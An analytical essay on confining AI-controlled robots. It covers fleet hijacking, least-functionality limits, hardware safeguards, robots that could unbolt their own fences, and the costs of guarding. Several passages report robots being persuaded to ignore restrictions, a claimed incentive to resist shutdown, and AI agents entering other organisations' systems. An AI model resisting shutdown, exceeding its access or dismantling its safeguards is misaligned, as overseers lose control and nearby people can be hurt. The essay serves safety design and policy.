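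If every infected robot infected one more each hour, one infected robot would lead to a total of 1,024 after ten hours. A fence doesn't block radio, but it keeps an infected robot from walking to others beyond its radio range. Confinement can therefore slow the spread of an infection as well as contain the robots that already have it.

The second case involved much simpler machines. In February 2026 a software engineer who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller found that his login also worked on almost 7,000 others in 24 countries, according to TechCentral.ie's *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner control* (2026). He could see through their cameras and listen through their microphones. The flaw was in DJI's server security, so stronger protection on each robot might not have helped. DJI has since issued a fix, according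 to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026).

Vermeer and colleagues had written that a hacked Roomba, a robot vacuum, could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The DJI case supports this for physical harm, because the 7,000 hijacked vacuums could trip people but couldn't turn on a stove. But they could still be used for spying, because they had cameras and microphones and could move around.

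### Three layers and least functionality

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies in a pyramid. At the base, makers design robots to be safe from the start, so that a robot with a serious fault goes somewhere it can wait without endangering anyone, and people monitor the crucial points of hazardous work. The middle layer is security against physical tampering and hacking. The top layer is the law, which includes liability, compulsory standards and a few bans, for example on armed civilian robots.

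The rules would become stricter as the robot became more capable and the place more sensitive. An office could use a robot vacuum freely, a military base might need extra rules for the same machine, and a command centre should ban it.

The idea that matters most for confinement is least functionality, which they take from cybersecurity guidance. A robot should have only the hardware and software that its task needs, and anyone who wants to add an ability should have to justify it. This applies to sensors, joints, motor strength and computing power. A simple formula shows what it adds to ordinary security:

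expected harm = p × n × h

Here p is the chance that someone exploits a shared flaw, n is the number of robots the flaw exposes, and h is the harm each could do. Security lowers p, restrictions on sales lower n, and least functionality lowers h. Nobody can measure p for an attack that hasn't been invented, but engineers can examine what a robot is physically able to do before it goes on sale. The formula does not account for the possibility that robots working together do more harm than the same number acting separately.

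The EU's machinery regulation already contains a similar rule, quoted in *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), that a machine shall not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". General-purpose robots fit this rule badly because people buy them for tasks that nobody has listed yet. The principle is easier to apply to each installation than to the product. A maker could sell one body with several kinds of base, hand and sensor, and the buyer would have to justify each part for a particular site.

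### Which policies survive a hijacking

The paper includes a box of example policies for mobile robots, five of which directly concern confinement. The table gives the danger each one addresses and what happens once an intruder controls the robot's main software. The last column is an engineering judgement, since the paper doesn't test the policies this way.

| Policy | Main danger | If the main software is compromised |
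|---|---|---|
| Limit speed, range of motion and torque | Malfunction, hijacking and wrong goals | Works if motors, gears and mechanical stops set the limit; fails if a software setting does |
| Install updates only at authorised wired stations | Hijacking through a remote update; faults from updating during work | Works only if the robot's storage physically rejects changes made elsewhere |
| Receive wireless signals only from authorised sources | Hijacking by radio | Works if the robot has no other receiver; a software filter fails |
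| Carry a receiver for geofence signals | Malfunction and careless operators | Works only if the receiver can stop the motors by itself |
| Carry a receiver for remote safe shutdown | Malfunction and hijacking | Works only if the receiver can stop the motors by itself and the robot is safe without power |

The limits on movement are the most dependable of these, because engineers can build them into the body. A motor's torque depends on the current it receives, and its top speed depends roughly on the battery voltage. A separate circuit that limits the current, together with a low-voltage battery, therefore restricts both, whatever the software commands. But the limit can't go below what the job requires. To hold a 10-kilogram box 60 centimetres in front of its shoulder, a robot needs a torque of at least:

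10 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 59 newton-metres

A hijacker could use that torque to press on someone with about 98 newtons at the same distance. The force would double if the hand were 30 centimetres from the shoulder.

Wired updates slow an attacker down but concentrate the risk in the charging stations. If every robot charges once every eight hours, the maker can repair the whole fleet in that time, but a malicious update planted at the maker would spread just as fast. The maker could send each update to 1% of the robots first and wait a day, but the other 99% would keep any old flaw a day longer. An intruder may not need an update at all, since Vermeer and colleagues point out that malicious instructions could misdirect a robot without any malicious code.

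If infected robots reject the repair, somebody may have to visit them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to study the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, warn that this could mean going to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. One technician visiting four sites a day would need 125 working days to cover a fleet at 500 sites. Permanent network connections would make repairs faster, but Alt and colleagues also consider them a security risk.

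The restriction on wireless reception is in tension with the rest of the box, which requires receivers for geofence signals, shutdown orders and human control. A simple circuit that recognises only "stop" and "keep away" would be less risky than an ordinary network connection because it can't deliver new software.

The proposed geofence transmitters would warn robots away from places such as oil refineries. If a transmitter fails or someone jams it, the robot can enter, just as a DJI drone could enter a zone missing from its map. A confined robot needs to follow the mower's rule and move only while it receives a signal. This rule also handles tampering better, because a robot that wrapped its antenna in foil would stop moving, whereas with a keep-out signal it could enter the prohibited area.

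An attacker can also jam a shutdown order. Jamming can't keep a robot running if its permission to operate expires, but healthy robots then stop whenever the radio link fails. Remote shutdown also gives attackers a new target. One threat in the paper is that someone disables self-driving cars to create traffic jams, and a thief could do this with stolen shutdown codes. The maker can reduce this danger by giving each site its own codes.

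### Computing on the robot and in the cloud

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest giving a robot only the processing power its job requires, so that an enemy can't run a very large AI model on it. Memory gives a rough idea of where such a limit might lie:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, mention one robot control model with seven billion parameters and another with a backbone of five billion. At two bytes per parameter, the two need about 14 and 10 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes. A robot with 16 gigabytes could therefore run either of the small models but not the large one.

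The gap could shrink. Engineers can compress each parameter to half a byte, so a model with 32 billion parameters could fit in the same 16 gigabytes. Small models also keep improving, so a limit that excludes dangerous models today may not exclude them in five years, when the same robots may still be in use. Buyers also want more computing power. Unitree has arranged to use one of NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips as a robot's brain, according to Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026).

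A robot also doesn't have to carry the model that controls it. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, note that many robot models are too large to run fully on the robot, so they run in the cloud. An enemy could likewise use a large model elsewhere to control a robot with little memory, provided the connection was fast enough. A limit on onboard computing therefore protects people only if the robot's connections are also restricted or the defenders can cut them. But a maker who bans wireless control has to put more computing power on the robot.

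### What a hijacker would gain from three robots

Robots with very different abilities to move can often do the same job. Suppose a ten-storey building has 1,000 square metres and 50 people on each floor, spread evenly. A company there could buy a fixed station with two arms, a similar pair of arms on a wheeled base that can't leave its floor, or a humanoid that can use doors and stairs. The station's arms reach 1.5 metres in every direction, covering about 7 square metres. The figures for the two mobile robots assume no locked door stops them.

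| | Fixed station | Wheeled base on one floor | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it could reach | 0.35 on average | 50 | 500, and more outside |
| What a hijacker gains | Control over whatever crosses the bench | Collisions, blocked exits and spying across the floor | Access to people and equipment throughout the building, and a way out |
| What still limits it | Its bolts and the length of its arms | Stairs, raised sills and locked doors | Locked doors, walls and its battery |

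Wheels multiply the number of people within reach by about 140, and legs multiply it by another ten. On this measure, whether the robot can move at all matters more than whether it has wheels or legs. The comparison leaves out what the robot could do once it arrived, and a humanoid built to use human equipment could probably do more.

The wheeled robot stays on its floor only if it can't use the lift. If it had arms, it could press the button and reach almost as much of the building as the humanoid. To prevent this, the owner would have to make the lift require a key, install a raised sill at its entrance, or choose a base that needs a prepared floor, like Amazon's shelf carriers, which rely on floor markers.

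A station that is bolted down can still cause harm through the products it makes. If it assembled car brakes, a hijacker could make it leave bolts loose and harm people hundreds of kilometres away. The factory would need to inspect the finished brakes with equipment that the hijacker couldn't control. If the station only sorted empty boxes, bolting it down and fencing it off would deal with most of the danger.

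### Separating safety from the AI model

Least functionality reduces what a robot can do, but a useful robot always keeps some dangerous abilities. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Fazl Barez (2026), an AI safety researcher at Oxford, calls for protections against these abilities that work even when the AI is wrong. They include a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

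There are good reasons not to rely on the model to restrain itself. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that people can persuade some AI-controlled robots to ignore their restrictions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models which refuse a request in chat don't always refuse it when they control a robot. Sinha and colleagues argue, without testing it, that even a robot with harmless goals has an incentive to resist being switched off. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had got into other organisations' computer systems.

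Barez also writes that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a strong enough wall holds a robot however it behaves. His point is sound for the homes and hospitals he has in mind, where the robot has to work among people and a wall would prevent that. The moving zones he proposes for such places are harder to keep independent of AI than a wall is. A zone around a person must move with the person, so the system has to detect where the person is, and Agility uses trained software for this on Digit 5.

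Kim and colleagues also want safety layers outside the model that it can't bypass, but they point out that physical limits would miss some dangers. A filter that checks speed, force and distance can prevent a collision, but it can't detect when handing over a knife is dangerous. They therefore add a gate that checks the robot's plans before the filter checks its movements. Such a gate often relies on another AI model, which can make mistakes or be fooled in the same ways as the model it checks.

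Barez's position can be reconciled with Sinha and colleagues' view that developers should not separate safety from the development of a robot's abilities. Sinha and colleagues object to companies that build a capable robot first and add protection later, while Barez is discussing which part of the finished robot should have final control. A company can train its model to behave safely from the start and still let a separate circuit override it. Sinha and colleagues also call it an important open question whether safety can move from software into hardware.

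For a robot in a fixed area, the boundary and the stop can be independent of the model because they need so little information. A switch can stop the robot at the gate regardless of why it is there. But deciding whether the robot should mix two cleaning products on its bench requires understanding the situation, so training and the extra checks matter more for that kind of decision.

### A robot that can use tools

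Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with physical access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails, which would make safety devices on the robot much harder to secure. They present this as an intuition and don't give an example of a robot doing it. But the concern follows directly from the manual work these robots are meant to do, since a robot that can repair a pump has most of the skills it needs to unbolt a fence.

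A barrier that a robot can dismantle still works if it holds for long enough:

time to get through > time to notice + time to stop the robot

If eight bolts hold a fence panel and the robot needs 30 seconds to remove each one, it can remove them all in four minutes, and a guard who takes ten minutes to arrive will be too late. A wire that runs through the panel and breaks when the panel moves could signal a stop within a fraction of a second. The builder can also put the bolt heads on the outside of the fence, or use bolts that don't fit the tools in the cell.

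The battery is a harder problem because the contactor that disconnects it has to be inside the robot, where the robot's hands might reach it. A seal or wire loop in the cover can detect an attempt to open it, and the contactor should then disconnect the battery. A robot with no battery, powered by an external cable, would lose power if it cut or unplugged the cable. This design works well for a robot at a fixed station but poorly for one that has to cross a warehouse.

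The objection is stronger if a whole fleet is hijacked, because a robot outside the cell could undo the bolts or open the gate for the one inside, even if the robot inside had no tools. A safety case therefore has to cover these other robots as well as the confined one. The builder has to either protect the outside of the boundary against any robot that can reach it or keep such robots out of the building.

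Least functionality also makes a fence more effective. A gripper shaped to lift bins can't hold a screwdriver, but a five-fingered hand can hold almost any tool within reach, so an owner who needs the hand gets less protection from the fence.

### The reservations, tested

Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans would be desirable or practical. They say few, if any, restrictions would have no drawbacks, because the abilities that help an attacker also make the robot valuable. They also expect it would be hard to get agreement, prevent evasion and inspect so many machines.

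The economic loss depends on the robot's job. Digit carries baskets between a press and a conveyor, so a ban on stairs would cost its owner almost nothing in that job. The same ban would make a robot that had to deliver medicines throughout a hospital much less useful.

A measure the United States adopted in July 2026 offers some evidence on agreement. The country's communications regulator, FCC (2026), put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale (Fenwick, *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, 2026). The definition covers machines that can move about, including humanoids. It exempts industrial arms and other stationary robots, according to a report by the trade site Humanoid.guide, *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks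 future foreign made models*.

The American government distinguished between fixed and mobile robots within a year of the RAND paper, although nothing in these accounts links the two. But the rule restricts robots by country of origin, so an American company can still sell humanoids with all three of the abilities that worry Vermeer and colleagues, and a software flaw shared by those robots would be just as serious. Chinese companies hold roughly 85% of the humanoid market, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026), so American makers may gain from the ban, but they would have more reason to oppose limits on what every robot can do. China's embassy has objected to the ban, Reuters reports, which suggests that an international agreement would be harder still.

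The RAND box also suggests banning AGI from robot controllers, but this would be easier to evade than a rule about stairs, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and a maker could deny that its model qualifies. An inspector can check a rule about stairs by putting the robot in front of a staircase. Physical rules still have gaps. For example, if the law exempted stationary robots, a company could sell a two-armed station and a wheeled base separately and leave the buyer to join them. Regulators could close that gap by testing the parts together, but they can't stop a criminal who builds a robot at home.

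Inspecting robot hardware may take less work than the number of robots suggests. If 1% of the robots in a fleet are altered, inspectors who check about 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the fleet is. If only one in a thousand is altered, inspectors must check about 3,000 for the same chance. Random checks can therefore show whether owners are widely breaking a rule, but they will probably miss the single altered robot that a determined attacker needs. Inspectors also need the right skills, and Perlo and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to judge the safety of AI-controlled robots.

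Software is harder to inspect because it can change after the inspection. Regulators can't forbid all changes, since robots need security updates. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that the FCC had to waive some of its own restrictions so that robots it had already authorised could still receive these updates. Each update could also alter a speed limit or stored map that an inspector had approved.

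## What confinement costs and when it pays

A company that confines a robot pays for fences and sensors, gives up floor space and some production, and loses whatever work the robot could have done elsewhere. Most of the people who publish figures on these costs sell fences, sensors or robots.

### The price of each part

Guarding is a small part of the cost of a robot cell. *Industrial Robot Integration*, a company guide, puts guarding and scanners at 8% to 12% of the installed cost of a typical cell, or $8,000 to $25,000, compared with 30% to 40% for the arm and its controller. The same company's *Robots in Manufacturing* puts safety, including the risk assessment, at 5% to 15%. Neither guide gives a source for its figures.

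A robot maker's rule of thumb gives similar amounts. In *Time and Money*, a manager at Yaskawa Motoman prices a small arm at $20,000 to $25,000 and integration, which includes safety, tooling and programming, at four to six times as much. The whole installation costs $100,000 to $175,000, and a 10% share for guarding comes to $10,000 to $17,500.

Sellers of safety equipment disagree about whether fencing a robot saves floor space. Sensory Robotics, whose camera system is meant to replace fences, says in Robotics and Automation News (2026) that cages take up valuable room. Fortress Safety, which sells gate interlocks, claims in *How Presence Sensing Devices can Protect Employees when Collaborating with Robots* that fixed guarding helps to reduce a machine's footprint. Veo Robotics sold fenceless sensing, but its *The Fallacy of Fencelessness, Why Cage Free is Best Part 1* explains why a fence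 can take less room. A safety system can control the robot but not the person, so an open cell needs a buffer zone in which the robot can stop before somebody reaches it.

Suppose an arm reaches 1.5 metres in every direction. A circular fence half a metre beyond its reach encloses about 13 square metres, while an open cell with a 1.7-metre buffer beyond its reach covers about 32. People can still walk through the buffer if the company accepts that the robot will slow down or stop, whereas the fence keeps them out of its smaller area all day. At an assumed rent of $100 per square metre a year, the fenced area costs $1,300 a year, so floor space matters mainly in a building that is already full.

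Waiting for a fence can cost as much as the fence itself. AZoBuild's *Integrating Safety and Automation*, which promotes wire-mesh guarding, reports that fully framed guards often need lengthy approval, while fitters can put up modular panels during planned downtime. If a robot would save its owner $2,000 a week, a four-week wait costs $8,000, the same as the cheapest guarding in the company guide.

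How much production a safety stop loses depends on how quickly the robot restarts. Sensory Robotics says that stopping, restarting and rechecking a robot after someone enters can take up to ten minutes. Four ten-minute stops in an eight-hour shift lose 40 minutes, or about 8% of production, but with one-minute restarts the loss is less than 1%. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds that safety stops are a major source of random variation in cycle time. This makes it harder to keep the next machine supplied.

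The Robot Report's rule of thumb is that labour alongside a robot costs 25% of the previous labour bill, or $37,500 a year in its example. That covers all the work people do around the robot, so confinement accounts for only part of it. Paying people to hold a dead-man switch day and night would cost about seven times as much.

There is no standard way to price the work lost by confining a robot. Keeping Digit between its press and conveyor loses almost nothing, but confining a robot that could also have served two other stations loses the work it would have done there.

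### How much speed an open cell gives up

A collaborative arm, or cobot, can work without a fence if it moves slowly enough that a collision doesn't injure anyone. A simple model treats the person's body as a spring. The energy of the collision compresses the spring until the force peaks:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μk)

Here v is the arm's speed, F is the highest force allowed, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass μ is the product of the arm's and the person's masses divided by their sum.

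If the arm and its load count as 15 kilograms and the person's torso as 40, the reduced mass μ is about 11 kilograms. With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.54 metres per second. A fenced arm might do the same job at two metres per second.

The production lost by working without a fence depends on how much of the job is movement. A cycle with two metres of travel and four seconds of gripping takes 5 seconds behind a fence and 7.7 seconds without one, so output falls by 35%. If the arm spends 20 seconds driving screws instead of four seconds gripping, output falls by only 11%.

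The arm can recover some of this speed if sensors measure its distance from people. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) compared both methods in a mock task. Performance was best when the robot ran at full speed until a person came within a set distance, then slowed to a speed safe for contact. It halted only if the person's head came too close. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025) describes a similar test with a robot that completed six cycles a minute when nobody was near. Slowing down in an outer zone kept more of that output than stopping immediately.

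The best evidence from working factories comes from Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. They work at Fraunhofer IPA and tested their own system in two cells at two companies. In each cell, a laser scanner already stopped the robot when someone entered an inner protective field and slowed it when someone entered an outer warning field. The minimum size of the inner field follows the same rule as the distance to a light curtain, with the robot's own movement included:

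R = vt + w(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate and w the person's walking speed, again 1.6 metres per second. C is the allowance for undetected intrusion and measurement errors.

A faster robot needs a larger field, so more passers-by step into it and stop the robot. The table illustrates this using invented traffic figures, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 5 m/s², and a C of 20 centimetres. In this example, each stop delays the robot by 20 seconds, and movement takes up 30% of the cycle at the highest speed.

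| Arm speed | Protective distance | Stops per hour | Output, compared with full speed and no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.96 m | 30 | 83% |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.53 m | 10 | 86% |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.14 m | 3 | 76% |

The middle setting works best here, but the fastest would be better where few people walk past. An engineer therefore needs to know how many people do, which nobody knows when the cell is new. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record people's positions over several shifts and separated those working at the cell from those walking past. They then replayed the recorded traffic against each possible field.

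In the cell that Bajrami and colleagues describe in detail, this allowed them to cut the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Two cells are too few to generalise from, as they acknowledge, and the test compared two sizes of field, not an open cell with a fenced one. They also cite a laboratory test in which continuously recalculating the zone cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. It used a single arm and idealised tracking of the person, so the gain in a factory would probably be smaller.

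Even a 9% gain didn't attract more companies. The two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In a German survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of the firms that install robots said safety standards limited what cobots could do, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell with new data. A company can avoid much of this reassessment by choosing the field before the cell starts operating.

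A heavy, fast arm can also work without a fence. Sensory Robotics says its certified system sets no limit on payload or speed, but a faster robot still needs a larger buffer. The certificate lists 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within performance level d.

Sales suggest that most buyers don't find cobots worthwhile yet. Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, citing the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, reports that cobots rose from 2.8% of new industrial robots in 2017 to almost 12%, or about 64,500 machines, in 2024. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* cites a market-research forecast of just under 10% for 2025 and 16% by 2030. The two series probably count cobots differently, so the lower figure for 2025 needn't mean their share fell. Neither series measures how many robots work without fences, because a company can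 put a cobot behind a fence or guard a conventional arm with scanners.

### One robot that goes everywhere, or a machine for each place

In *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots*, Rodney Brooks opposes designs that require changes to the customer's building. People have suggested that his company, Robust AI, use rubber floors, charging systems under the floor, and coded markers on every pillar. He objects that builders have to install the equipment first, which causes delay and sometimes downtime, and that the customer ends up paying for it, which lowers the return on the robot. He adds that the higher price and longer wait make the decision to buy harder.

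His company sells mobile robots for existing buildings, so the argument favours its products. It also applies to a fence or a loop of wire under the floor, but doesn't rule them out. Kiva persuaded Staples and Zappos to prepare their floors with markers because the robots were expected to make workers much faster. Amazon later owned both the robots and the warehouses, so it had no outside customer to persuade.

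Brooks also points out that robots can use equipment people have already installed for themselves, such as hospital Wi-Fi. Confinement can benefit in the same way, since a storeroom that already has solid walls and a lockable door is a cheap place to keep a robot.

*The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts that a humanoid could replace a factory worker without much rebuilding, because conveyor belts are at hand height and walkways are made for human legs. One robot could also move between stations that each need only a few hours of work a day.

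The think tank still expects redesigned factories to outperform old ones that use humanoids. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept the old layout and gained little. Productivity rose substantially only after engineers rearranged the machines to follow the flow of production. A humanoid in an old factory may likewise be a temporary improvement. Setup is most of the cost of installing an industrial robot. AI could reduce that cost by letting a fixed arm handle parts that arrive in slightly different positions, which would weaken one of the humanoid's main advantages.

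In *Beyond the humanoid hype*, Romain Moulin (2025) argues for special-purpose machines by comparing a humanoid with a dishwasher. He prices humanoids at $50,000 to $250,000, while a dishwasher costs about $1,000 and cleans plates faster. Moulin runs Exotec, which sells specialised warehouse robots. He allows that humanoids may make sense where tasks vary widely and the space was designed for people, such as a home.

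David Brandt, chief technology officer of the cobot maker Universal Robots, doubts that humanoids can be reliable enough. In Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026), he compares a humanoid with about 200 independent movements to an industrial arm with six. If each joint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day, a six-joint arm fails about once in 1,670 days and a machine with 200 joints about once in 50. Most current humanoids have far fewer than 200 joints, but one with 40 would still fail about once in 250 days, almost seven times as often as the arm.

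### A break-even example

Suppose a factory with three similar stations runs 4,000 hours a year. It could bolt a two-armed robot to the floor at one station, or buy a humanoid that walks between all three. The figures below are assumptions, and the humanoid's price is within Moulin's range. Standard Bots' *How much do robots cost?* (2023), a robot seller's guide updated with 2026 prices, puts advanced humanoids at more than $200,000.

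| | Confined robot, one station | Free-moving robot, three stations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and setup | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Guarding | $15,000 | none |
| Cost per year over five years | $33,000 | $60,000 |
| Floor space per year | $2,000 | none |
| Total per year | $35,000 | $60,000 |
| Output when there is work | 96% | 60% |

The confined robot loses 4% of its output because people enter twice a shift and each restart takes ten minutes. The humanoid loses 40% because it has to walk between stations, charge its battery and slow down near people.

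Let u be the share of the time that each station has work for a robot. The two robots cost the same per hour of work when:

u = (C × q) / (F × (1 − d))

C and F are the yearly costs of the confined and free-moving robots, q is the humanoid's output, and d is the share of output the confined robot loses to stops. The formula holds if the three stations together have enough work to keep the humanoid busy. With the figures above, u is 37%, so the confined robot is cheaper if each station has more work than that. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

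| Change | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Guarding costs $30,000 instead of $15,000 | 40% |
| People enter eight times a shift instead of twice | 42% |
| Each robot also takes a quarter of a worker's time, at $30 an hour | 45% |
| Confined robot is a humanoid in a fence, at $250,000 including guarding | 54% |
| Free-moving robot and its setup cost $200,000 instead of $300,000 | 55% |
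| Free-moving robot's output is 90% | 55% |
| Free-moving robot's output is 30% | 18% |

Whether a confined robot is cheaper than a humanoid depends on how busy its station is. The confined robot costs about $46 per hour of work if its station is busy 20% of the time and $11 if it is busy 80% of the time, while the humanoid costs $25 in both cases. Doubling the price of the guarding adds less than 9% to the confined robot's cost. The humanoid's price and working speed affect the comparison much more, but they are the least certain figures because few humanoids have worked outside a cell.

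A company that fences in a humanoid pays for legs it hardly uses, so it needs a busier station to justify the purchase than a company that buys arms on a fixed base. This comparison counts only the company's own costs and leaves out the harm either robot might do to other people.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

The company pays for the fence, but an accident mostly harms someone else. A worker or visitor can lose their life, and a hijacked robot can injure people who have never dealt with its owner. If a fence costs the company c a year and would prevent an accident with a yearly probability p, the fence saves the company money only when:

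p > c / (what the accident would cost the company)

The calculation for society counts the full harm instead of only the company's share. Suppose the fence and its floor space cost $5,000 a year, as in the example, and society values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use. The fence is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of a death by at least 1 in 2,000.

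The company's threshold can be much higher than society's. AJIN USA had to pay $1.5 million after Regina Elsea's death. A company that expected to pay that amount would save money with the fence only if the yearly chance of a death was above 1 in 300. After Wanda Holbrook's death, the settlement and the proposed fine came to $132,000, which puts the threshold at 1 in 26. These figures leave out lost production, legal fees and damage to a company's reputation, and many managers would pay for a fence to protect their staff. But when the real risk lies between society's threshold and the company's, a company that looks only at its own costs will choose less confinement than society would want.

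Delay reduces what a settlement costs a company. Hackaday describes how a transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams to death at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. His estate received a settlement from the manufacturer only many years later. At an interest rate of 8%, a company that expects to pay $1 million in ten years needs to set aside only about $460,000 today.

A company also can't pay more than it owns. If its hijacked robots caused $500 million of damage and it had $20 million, the other $480 million would fall on the victims, their insurers or the public. Another problem arises when different companies' robots share a software flaw, because a fence that contains one company's infected robots also protects its neighbours' robots, and the neighbours pay nothing towards it.

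Makers and buyers also have different incentives. AgriTechTomorrow reports that companies using humanoids currently bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls. This gives buyers a reason to keep the fence, while makers gain sales by promising that their robots don't need one. Brandt, whose company competes with humanoid makers, argues that humanoids' promise depends on accepting much less safety than factories demand of robot arms. In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, the International Federation of Robotics, whose industry would benefit from predictable rules, calls for clearly defined liability.

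Liability changes a company's choice only if the payment is large and likely enough. An insurer can influence that choice before an accident happens by charging less for an enclosed robot. In the example, a discount of more than $5,000 a year would make the fence pay for itself even if the company expected no accidents.
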